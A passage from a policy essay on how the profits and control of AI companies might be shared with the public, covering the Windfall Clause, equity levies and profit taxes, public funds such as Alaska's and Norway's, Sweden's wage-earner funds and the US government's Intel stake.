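Several researchers have checked whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%.

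These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score badly. Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on vague wording and the lack of any system to monitor compliance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria and also found that the policies were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its word. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that many signatories of an accord on AI and elections never reported their progress, despite promising transparency.

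Companies have also withdrawn promises when they became burdensome to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, but the companies' policies are public, so the changes are easy to check.

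A promise to pay money should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because anyone can check whether a payment arrived, and a company that pays late does not fall behind its competitors in releasing a product. The windfall schedule would also avoid the vagueness that Wang and Stelling criticise. But OpenAI's profit cap was precise and legally binding, and the company still removed it by agreement with its nonprofit parent. A distributor therefore needs to be independent enough to refuse a bad renegotiation, as well as able to sue.

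### Constitutional challenges to an equity levy

A compulsory levy doesn't depend on companies' promises, but it would have to withstand any court challenge. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. They would have two main arguments.

One objection is that the government would be taking private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a scheme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices. Opponents could argue that taking half of a company's stock is no different. If they won, the government would have to pay for the shares. Sanders estimates their value at $7 trillion, which is more than the federal government collects in a year, and the public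 would gain only the shares' future growth and voting rights.

Supporters of a levy paid in shares can reply that courts have long distinguished taxes from takings, since otherwise the government would have to refund every tax. The 1929 decision on Maryland's oyster shells suggests that a tax can be payable in goods. But Maryland took 10% of the shells, and shells, unlike shares, can't give the state seats on a company's board. The more control the public gets with its shares, the more the levy resembles an uncompensated taking.

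The other argument is that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income from this rule, but shares that a company issues to the government are not income to the company. Apportionment would make the levy unworkable. Mississippi has a little under 1% of the country's population, so Congress would have to collect about $60 billion of the $7 trillion there, although the state has hardly any AI companies to tax.

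Supporters would probably call the levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress does not have to apportion. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1911 when it upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. The Sanders bill is also framed as a tax on AI activity. But that earlier tax took 1% of a company's income each year, while a one-time charge of half the company looks much more like a tax on property. The outcome is hard to predict, and if the courts struck down the levy because it wasn't apportioned, the public would probably get no shares.

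A tax on annual profits avoids this risk almost entirely because the Sixteenth Amendment plainly covers such a tax. A negotiated donation also avoids the risk because the company consents to it.

### Repeal and lobbying

A profit tax is more likely to fail in the legislature than in court. Congress can repeal a tax or cut its rate with the same majority needed to pass it. The federal corporate tax has lasted for more than a century, but Congress cut the rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. Special taxes on one industry don't last as long. Congress introduced a windfall profit tax on crude oil in 1980 and repealed it in 1988, when oil prices were so low that it raised almost nothing.

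Australia shows how an industry can defeat a tax on its rents. In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's government announced a 40% tax on mining companies' "super profits". The industry spent about A$22 million on a campaign against it, and within two months Rudd's party had replaced him, though he had other political troubles. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a narrower tax with the three largest companies. It raised A$126 million in its first six months, compared with a forecast of A$2 billion for the year, and the next government abolished it in 2014.

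The mining campaign cost very little compared with the money at stake, and opponents of California's wealth tax have already raised far more than that campaign cost. A company that owed $210 billion a year under a 21% profit tax could spend $1 billion on lobbying and still gain on average if that raised its chance of escaping one year's tax by half a percentage point.

A public fund is harder to abolish once citizens receive money from it, but its benefits can shrink. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of its oil fund, which has survived for half a century, but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Governments also sell shares they own in companies. Britain owned a majority of the oil company BP for decades but had sold its whole stake by 1987.

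One advantage of the Windfall Clause is that a change of government does not end a private contract. If a company's lobbyists persuaded a legislature to repeal a tax, the distributor could still sue under a contract the company had signed years earlier. Congress could pass a law overriding the contract, but cancelling a gift to charity is harder to defend in public than cutting a tax.

### A company richer than most states

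A company at the threshold for windfall profits would earn about $1.17 trillion a year, and only a handful of governments collect more than that in revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers and witnesses. They propose choosing courts in countries with reliable enforcement and giving the distributor an ownership stake, but they accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

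A contract cannot protect against a company that has overpowered the state, because the distributor relies on the state's courts and police to collect. The Clause is most useful when the company dominates the legislature but judges remain independent. Taxes work better when the legislature is independent and the company finds a loophole, because lawmakers can amend the tax, whereas the distributor cannot change the contract unless the company agrees.

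A commitment needs less enforcement if an independent body already holds shares in the company for the public. If those shares are of the same class as other investors' shares, the company can withhold the public's dividend only by also withholding dividends from pension funds and its own founders. If the public held a special class of shares, other investors would not share its loss. Even with shares of the same class, the company can go decades without paying dividends, and its managers can pay themselves in new shares that dilute everyone else's.

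States have brought very powerful companies under control before, but slowly. The British East India Company ruled much of India and at its height had an army larger than Britain's, while many members of Parliament owned its stock. It needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. Parliament used the renewals to end the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's government of India in 1858, after a major rebellion. A government that licensed AI companies for limited periods could similarly refuse renewal to one that had not paid its taxes or honoured a Windfall Clause.

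## Who decides how the money is spent and who receives it

Even when a contract or tax law forces a company to pay, whether the money does any good depends on who spends it. The proposals give control of the spending to very different people.

| Who decides | Where | Who can replace or overrule them | Who can receive money |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent distributor | Windfall Clause | Depends on its charter | Anyone in the world |
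| The company's own board | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The trust and shareholders who choose the directors | Anyone the board picks |
| A company's parent foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Two state attorneys general, in some cases | Any charitable cause |
| A legislature | Profit taxes | Voters | Mostly its own citizens |
| A commission that manages the shares and a Congress that spends the income | Sanders bill | The president and the Senate choose commissioners, voters choose Congress | Americans |
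| Each household | Bruenig's American Solidarity Fund | Nobody, once the payment arrives | Every American adult, equally |

Experts at a charity can send money wherever it does the most good, but the people who need it cannot vote them out. Legislators answer to voters at home, so they have little reason to spend much abroad. They can also quietly undo their promises, as happened when several American states pledged lottery profits to schools and then cut the tax money they spent on schools. Equal payments to households leave less room for favouritism, but someone still has to set the amount.

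### Four tests for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues list four criteria for a distributor. The first is effectiveness, which could mean doing the most good per dollar or, more narrowly, repairing the harm that AI does, such as unemployment. The second is accountability, which means that powerful people cannot divert the money. They suggest written reasons for major decisions, rewards for whistleblowers and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries. The third is legitimacy, which means that the beneficiaries have some voice, perhaps through elections or a right to sue. The fourth is the company's consent, since no company has to sign. A distributor could encourage a company to sign by publicising the company's generosity or giving it some influence over the spending.

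These aims conflict. GiveWell, which compares charities, has found that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than giving people cash, but cash lets them choose for themselves. Keeping influence over the spending also persuades a company to sign, but accountability is meant to limit that influence.

### A fund, a trust and a set of research groups

An appendix to the 2020 report outlines three possible distributors. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would fund only highly cost-effective projects. Most of its design is meant to guard against corruption. Several managers would have to approve each grant. They would come from and live in different countries and vote anonymously, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own nation. A cap on what any one country could receive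 would limit the damage if somebody bribed a manager.

The fund's charter would also give a named outside party the right to sue the managers for misusing money. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed this device, which he calls a contract plaintiff, because usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers, and they have little incentive to.

The second model, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold them to the ordinary legal duties of trustees. There would be several trusts in different countries, so that if a government seized one, the payments would go to the others. The trust might also buy the company that funds it, perhaps with the consent of a majority of beneficiaries. Some of the money would then return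 to the company's investors.

The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on applying AI to the United Nations' development goals. National governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would share the seats on an oversight body. This body could release money only to separate groups, called pods, for areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Each pod could hire researchers, create training data and buy computing power.

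The best choice depends partly on the size of the windfall. A company with a profit of $300 billion would owe about $1.8 billion under the 2020 schedule. Divided equally, that is 22 cents for each person on Earth, less than it would cost to deliver. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about 360,000 lives if those charities could expand that far without their costs rising. A trust for everyone makes sense only for much larger sums. The grant-making fund is harder to justify for very large sums, because a few dozen experts who handled $777 billion a year would have more to spend than most governments.

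Residents of rich countries might also object if a fund spent all its money in poor countries because that was most cost-effective. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider guaranteeing each country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. That would make the fund less effective but easier for governments to accept.

### The present-day Windfall Trust

The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the original plan for a fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. The fund would have paid the most economically vulnerable people first and gradually built up a minimum income for all. The institute worked on its legal structure, investment rules and payment formulas, and by late 2024 was turning the project into a separate organisation. A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust exists today, but it did not become a trust for everyone.

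That organisation now mainly advises governments. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its chief executive, calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps institutions prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a shrinking tax base. The organisation publishes a fortnightly newsletter on AI economics and a catalogue of policy proposals. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers the catalogue as a starting point for governments that have no plan. The organisation also intends to help individual countries write such plans. Britain's minister for AI has attended one of its events, according to Policy in Practice, a British consultancy.

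No company is known to have promised the Windfall Trust any profits, and the Trust is not known to have paid anyone an income. Its change of direction is understandable while the Windfall Clause has no signatories, but it means that a company wanting to sign the Clause now would have no global trust ready to receive the money.

### Larks's objection

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous writer Larks, argues that the Clause would make executives more powerful. Larks points out that a large company's profits normally go to a broad group of shareholders, including pension funds and index fund investors, and the chief executive can freely spend only his or her own portion. If the company must instead give much of its profit to good causes, and its managers choose the causes, control over that money moves from many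 shareholders to a few executives.

Suppose the chief executive owns 10% of the company. Without a clause, 10% of the profits are hers. If a clause commits half of all profits, she keeps 5% and decides how another 50% is spent. The 2020 schedule is milder but has a similar effect at high profits. On a profit of $5 trillion, the company would owe $777 billion. Her own portion would fall from $500 billion to about $422 billion, but she would direct about $1.2 trillion in total, counting both her portion and the company's payment.

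A windfall clause would bar a chief executive from spending the donated profits on yachts. Larks replies that very rich people often care more about politics, and that almost any political project can claim to benefit humanity. Legal duties and transparency rules catch executives who enrich themselves, but they do little to stop one who prefers her own causes to better ones. Larks expects company boards to be equally weak at constraining executives. A board might refuse to fund terrorism but would let management choose between ordinary charities, especially where founders hold extra votes.

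The essay also argues that this would intensify competition between AI companies. Many technology executives are politically active and dislike each other's politics. An executive who loses to a rival with ordinary shareholders can at least own some of the rival's stock. If the winner would instead direct trillions of dollars towards causes the loser opposes, losing is much worse, and each company has more reason to hurry.

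### What the text of the Clause supports

One reader replied that the models in the 2020 appendix give the money to a trust that the AI company does not control. The text supports this, since it defines the distributor as the other party to the contract, and the company's chief executive does not choose the grants in any of the three models. Larks's claim that executives would control the windfall therefore misdescribes the proposal.

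However, the text leaves room for company influence. It suggests giving companies some say in the spending, and the AI for Good Fund would give them seats on its oversight body. A company could even pay part of its obligation in computing power or AI services if a pod asked for them. Most importantly, the 2020 report does not require a particular distributor, so a company could offer to sign only with one it liked.

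Larks replied to the reader that no company had set up a binding trust, and that if one did, its managers would have a great deal of discretion over its design. This practical version of the objection has held up well. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company chose a wholly owned subsidiary over a charity so that it could shift between forms of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), as of late October Anthropic had not decided who would receive the money or who would govern the fund.

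Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, the most direct use that Larks feared. But the subsidiary avoids a rule that makes American private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $5.5 billion on a stake worth $110 billion.

Larks's preferred remedy is for all AI companies to name the same recipients in advance. Larks considers equal cash payments to everyone, the United Nations, the US government and a permanent investment in the world's stock markets, and finds a problem with each. The reader who cited the 2020 appendix also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken the incentive to race, but noted that shareholders who already give to charity could give less of their own money.

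Naming recipients in advance also has a drawback, because needs change. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent to young married craftsmen who had completed an apprenticeship. As apprenticeships declined, the cities ran short of eligible borrowers. A distributor with a broad purpose can adapt, provided the company cannot appoint or remove the people who run the distributor.

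### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state first planned to pay people $50 for each year they had lived there since 1959. The US Supreme Court rejected this as unfair to newcomers, and the state has since paid all eligible residents, children and adults, equally.

For more than thirty years Alaska followed a formula that set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average income. The governor's veto in 2016 ended that practice. A 2018 law then let the state draw about 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both dividends and public services, but did not set how much should go to each. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so dividends now compete with schools, roads and health care for money, and legislators argue over the amount each year. The old formula is still law, and in 2025 it would have produced well over $3,000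 a person, but residents got $1,000.

The fund has done well. It now holds $91 billion, according to Schena. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, when oil was expensive, then fell. The state has set it at $1,200 for 2026, which costs about $750 million, less than a fifth of what the state can draw from the fund.

Cutting an equal dividend hurts poor families most. If each person loses $2,000, a family of four loses $8,000, which is 20% of a $40,000 income but only 2% of a $400,000 income. An income tax that raised the same sum could take far more from the richer family. Alaska's legislators have still found it easier to shrink the dividend than to bring back an income tax, which the state abolished in 1980.

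The best evidence on whether such payments discourage work comes from *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu. They compared Alaska after 1982 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mixture of other states whose labour markets had resembled Alaska's before then. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

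Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. This is good evidence that a modest AI dividend would not lead large numbers of people to stop working. It is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on. Local spending also creates jobs only if businesses hire people to meet the extra demand, which they might not do if AI could do the work more cheaply.

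### Norway's withdrawal rule

Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth a little over $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of its 5.6 million people, but does not pay the money directly to residents. All of the state's net oil income goes into the fund, and money comes out only when parliament votes to spend it through the national budget. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, withdrawals should on average not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first put at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. At 3%, the fund can provide about $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 a person, and it pays for roughly a quarter of government spending.

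The rule is a political agreement that parliament could abandon with a simple majority, but successive governments of left and right have broadly kept to it. It allows larger withdrawals in bad years, as in the pandemic. Several arrangements make the fund harder to raid. The central bank manages the investments under instructions from the finance ministry, the fund publishes everything it owns, and it may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's votes. It also invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a local factory.

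A separate council advises on which companies the fund should exclude on ethical grounds. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly out of concern that the fund might have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Norway's safeguards on how much the government withdraws have so far held up better than its safeguards on what the fund owns.

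Supporters of dividends often expect that voters who receive cheques will defend the fund. Alaska's voters have defended its capital fairly well but lost much of the dividend. Norway has kept its spending rule without cheques, helped by high ordinary taxes that make its government need the money less. It also had a capable civil service and high public trust before it found oil. An American AI fund would be closer to Alaska's. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have to approve the spending every year, and it could use the money to avoid raising taxes.

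### Americans or everyone

Both funds pay only their own residents, and nearly every American proposal for AI would do the same. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* notes that an equity levy would help only the small share of the world's population with a US passport. Private donors can also restrict their gifts by country. Elon Musk has promised one share of his rocket company, SpaceX, to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

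The case for sharing more widely is that AI may harm people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could stop poor countries from growing rich through manufacturing with cheap labour, as others have often done. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a modelling study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones, which have fewer industries that can use it and less of the infrastructure it needs.

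An extra dollar also helps poor people more than rich people. Economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to income, which would make it worth fifty times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as to someone who lives on $50,000. If a US fund sent a tenth of its payments to people with the lower income and the rest to people with the higher one, that tenth would do over five times as much good as the rest.

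The next table shows what people in poorer countries could expect if one American company earned $5 trillion in a year.

| Arrangement | What poorer countries would get |
|---|---|
| Windfall Clause with equal payments | About $95 a year for each person |
| Windfall Clause that pays the poorest first | About $970 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty |
| US profit tax | Nothing, unless Congress spent some of it on foreign aid |
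| Sanders bill or a 5% stake for a US fund | No payments |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Whatever Anthropic's board chose to give |
| Public developer that gives its models away, as Switzerland does | Free models, for those with the computers to run them |

The $777 billion donation in the second row would more than double the incomes of the world's poorest people. It would be more than three times what all rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024. But nobody has promised these sums. Governments can compel payment but have little reason to share the proceeds with everyone. Money raised under the Clause could be shared that widely, but only if companies choose to sign.

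*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses sharing access to AI systems and the resources needed to build them, such as computing power, as well as cash. Sharing access and resources would let poorer countries develop their own industries instead of waiting for a foreign donor, and would cost less than sharing cash. In February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, which is less than a thirtieth of the value of Anthropic's 5% stake.

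A national fund can help foreigners if its government chooses to. Norway gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid, one of the highest rates in the world, while the United States gave about 0.2% in 2024 and closed its main aid agency the following year. American voters would have some grounds for spending the revenue from an AI levy at home, since their legislature would impose it and many of the workers who lost their jobs to AI would be American. That argument is weaker for profits AI companies earn from customers abroad.

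Poorer countries would do better if they could tax AI companies' profits themselves. UN members are negotiating a tax convention, due in 2027, and a separate protocol on cross-border services that could cover AI subscriptions. The United States, where most of those companies are based, withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

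## Whether sharing profits changes who holds power

Receiving money from an AI company does not give people a say in what it does. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the Windfall Clause would share the profits from AI but "does not distribute control of it", and that any shares the company donated would carry no votes. They sympathise with people who want everyone to have a say over such a powerful technology, but they mostly leave the question of control aside because it is more complex than the question of who should benefit.

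Critics think control matters more than a share of the profits, and that a yearly donation would leave control with the same people. It might even protect their position, since the public may be more lenient towards a generous company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing the Clause could give a company political cover for unethical conduct, but think the Clause could be worthwhile anyway.

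### What a signatory could still spend on politics

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that sharing profits would shift some power indirectly. Wealth brings political influence, so a company and its shareholders would lose some influence if they gave up part of their wealth. Governments would then find it easier to regulate an AI monopoly. Organisations that received the donations could lobby against the company and act as a counterweight.

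Under the 2020 schedule, however, a signatory would keep most of its profit. It would keep more than 99% of a $1 trillion profit and about 84% of a $5 trillion profit, or $4.2 trillion before tax. A company with trillions left could easily afford to spend heavily on politics. All federal lobbying in the United States cost about $4.4 billion in 2024, and that year's federal elections cost roughly $15 billion.

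The Clause would even offset part of the company's lobbying costs. The donation is based on profit before income tax, and lobbying expenses reduce that profit, so an extra $1 billion of lobbying would cut the donation by $200 million in the 20% bracket. American tax law generally avoids this problem by not letting companies deduct lobbying costs, and a Windfall Clause could include the same rule.

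Using the money as a political counterweight is more promising. A distributor that received $777 billion a year and spent 1% of it on advocacy would spend $7.8 billion, more than was spent on all federal lobbying in 2024. If the company's profit were $1 trillion, however, 1% of the donation would be only $88 million. American charities also may not support candidates and can lobby only to a limited extent, so the distributor would need a legal form that permits this spending.

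Recipients might also hesitate to oppose a company that funded them. And if the company's executives chose the recipients, as Larks fears, the donations could increase the executives' influence. The Clause would therefore create a serious counterweight to the company only if the windfall were very large and the distributor were independent.

### Half the income and a quarter of the votes

Owning shares does not guarantee control either. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own 20 shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 80 shares with one vote each. The founders have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, but are entitled to only 20% of the dividends. The company then issues 100 new shares to a public fund.

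| | Founders | Other investors | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before the new shares | 20% | 80% | None |
| Votes before the new shares | 71% | 29% | None |
| Income after the new shares | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Votes if the 100 new shares are ordinary | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| Votes if the new shares match the existing classes | 36% | 14% | 50% |

With ordinary shares, the public would get half the income but only 26% of the votes, and the founders could still outvote everyone else combined. To give the public half the votes, the company would have to issue 280 ordinary shares to it, which would also entitle it to 74% of the income. Some real companies have a similar gap between ownership and votes, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the shares but controls about 60% of the votes.

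Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, avoids this problem by matching every class of existing shares. In the example, the Treasury would receive 20 shares with ten votes each and 80 ordinary ones. That is exactly half the votes, but it could be a majority of those cast, because some shareholders never vote. If a tenth of the other votes went unused, the public would have nearly 53%.

In 2023, Anthropic gave its new Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of stock that elects directors. If that class still exists, matching every class would give the Treasury as many of those shares as the trust holds, and the two could deadlock over whom to elect. The public would also get no part of any power that rests on a contract instead of shares.

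### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden's unions tried to use new shares to gradually transfer control of companies. After the Second World War, they had bargained for equal pay for similar work, however profitable the employer was. This held wages down at the most successful companies, and their shareholders kept the difference. LO, the main union confederation, asked the economist Rudolf Meidner to find a remedy.

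In 1975 Meidner and his colleagues Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond proposed that larger companies each year issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to union-run funds. The money would stay in the company, but dividends and votes would gradually move to the funds. Meidner said openly that he wanted to take away the power that came with ownership.

The speed of the transfer would have depended on profits. If a company's annual profit is a fraction *r* of its value, the funds' stake after *n* years is:

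1 − 1/(1 + 0.2*r*)^*n*

If a company's profits were 10% of its value, the funds would own a majority of it after about 35 years. At 20%, it would take about 18 years. Sweden held elections every three years at the time, so opponents of the plan would have had many chances to stop it.

They did not need that long. LO adopted the plan in 1976, but its political allies, the Social Democrats, lost office the same year. By the time they returned to power in 1982, employers had organised a large campaign against the funds, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm. Even Social Democratic leaders were unenthusiastic. During the parliamentary debate that December, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about them.

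The law parliament passed was far milder than Meidner's plan. It set up five regional funds and financed them with a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. The funds bought shares on the stock market instead of companies having to issue shares to them, and no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. The funds received new money only until 1990 and never owned more than a small part of the market. The centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished them, and much of their capital went to research foundations.

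The weaker law still provoked as much opposition as the original plan, partly because employers feared it was a first step. It also gave voters little reason to defend the funds, which paid households no dividend. A supporter of S. 4825 could conclude that it is better to transfer the votes at once and pay citizens directly. But the bill would take in a day what Meidner wanted to take over decades, so companies would have even more reason to fight it.

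### The government's stake in Intel

The US government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how a state can influence a company without voting its shares. According to Intel, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. It funded the purchase with $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid. The government also dropped the profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grants, so it gave up a contractual claim on profits when it took shares.

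On paper, the government is a passive owner. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board except in limited circumstances. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Before the agreement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares and did not intend to meddle, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

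The government's promise to vote with the board strengthens Intel's managers, which a stake without votes would not do. If every share is voted, investors who oppose the board now need about 55.5% of the shares that the government does not own to win a vote. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports that Intel warned investors that the stake reduces other stockholders' voting and governance rights.

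The agreement was also not entirely voluntary. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court papers that WIRED obtained from a shareholder lawsuit. In August 2025 President Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Later that month, David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the mistake of thinking he was in a negotiation. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences.

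According to its minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive. It approved the deal two days later. The shareholder who sued calls this extortion, while Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Since then the government has taken an active role at Intel. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026, according to 龙's Chinese-language account *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, that Tan travels to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials and speaks regularly with Lutnick about customers and progress. Intel's chief financial officer briefs the Commerce Department every quarter, although the agreement gives the government no information rights. Officials have also pressed Intel to expand a plant in New Mexico.

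The government has also helped Intel find customers. In summer 2025, when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked for relief from a planned 100% tariff on imported semiconductors, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Trump later announced that Apple and Intel would work together and said the government's stake was worth $60 billion, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*. That is nearly seven times what the government paid in grants.

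It is hard to know how much of this influence comes from the shares. The threat of tariffs would have given the government power over Apple even without a stake in Intel, and the pressure on Apple began around the time of the investment. But the stake gives officials a financial reason to favour Intel over its competitors.

This influence has not necessarily served the wider public. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Lutnick objecting that the deal contained no conditions to protect workers and taxpayers. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public ownership, complain that the administration invested with little or no public debate. The Intel deal therefore shows that a stake can increase a president's influence over a company without giving citizens more say.

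### The fear of joining company power to state power

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, argued against public ownership in June 2026, saying it would combine the power of AI companies with the power of the state. This objection deserves more weight for AI than for most industries because AI could help a government watch, persuade and coerce its own citizens.

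A government has police, courts and an army. An AI company may have systems that can read millions of messages, find weaknesses in computer networks or guide weapons. While the two remain separate, each can restrain the other. The government can regulate or prosecute the company, and the company can refuse a demand and challenge it in court. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If the government appointed half of a company's board, the company would probably find it much harder to refuse such a demand or sue.

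AI systems that always obeyed their owner would also remove an older safeguard, which is that governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and those people sometimes refuse. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers would not attack the crowds protesting against President Ferdinand Marcos, and he fled the country. On this view, private owners with too much power are dangerous, but a ruler who controlled both the army and the most capable AI would be worse, because nobody would be left to stop him.

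The state could get its way without winning every vote. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that directors elected by other shareholders might change their positions for fear of government retaliation. It also predicts that companies would use their government directors to obtain contracts and seek rules that keep out new competitors. The fund's supporters may trust the commissioners they expect, but a later president with very different aims would inherit the same powers.

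Sanders shares this fear but proposes the opposite remedy. His Senate office says that fewer than a dozen technology billionaires are currently set to determine the future of AI, and that the public commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Voters can remove a president, but they cannot remove a founder who holds most of a company's shareholder votes. A rich enough company might also gain control of the government by funding election campaigns and supplying services the government could not do without.

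The Intel case weakens both positions. Private ownership did not protect Apple or Intel from government pressure through tariffs and delayed grants, so keeping AI companies private would not be enough to keep them independent of the state. But the case also gives little reason to hope that government influence will be democratic. That danger is greatest if a single body that the president can dominate holds voting shares in every major AI company, and much smaller if a fund holds only non-voting shares.

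### Safeguards on a public owner

Besides its party limit and its ban on dismissing commissioners without cause, the U.S. Senate text of S. 4825 has rules against conflicts of interest. Commissioners and their families may not own shares in the companies. Commissioners must put their other shareholdings in a blind trust, which an outside manager runs without telling them what it holds. They must also withdraw from decisions that uniquely affect a recent employer. Every year, the commission must report the main positions its representatives have taken on company boards.

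These rules are better at preventing personal enrichment than political control. If one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, it would control every stage of the appointments. It could give only four of the seven seats to its own members, but it could fill the other three with sympathetic independents.

The ban on dismissal may not hold either. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law gave them similar protection. The Court suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. The bill's supporters compare the new commission to the Federal Reserve, but the bill would place the commission inside the Treasury Department.

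The commission's goals would also give it great freedom. A president who wanted an AI company to monitor protesters could call this "public safety", one of the five goals in the bill, and no shareholder could sue a director for pursuing it. Congress could reduce this risk by forbidding the commission from requesting users' data or directing how a company's models answer political questions. It could also divide the shares among several funds, each run by appointees of a different body, so that no single official could control all the votes.

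Outside supervision would also help. When Congress created a $700 billion fund to rescue banks and other companies in 2008, it also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and required regular audits. Fortune (2026) reports that today's government shareholdings have none of these. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counts about 30 deals and criticises them as not very transparent.

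The 2008 rescue also shows that a government can own a company and largely leave it alone. The Treasury held about 61% of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy but did not run its daily business. The Treasury later sold the shares at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB. Leaving companies alone would make little sense under S. 4825, since Sanders wants the public to use its votes. But any rule that stops a government from misusing those votes also limits how the public can use them.

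### When people lose their leverage

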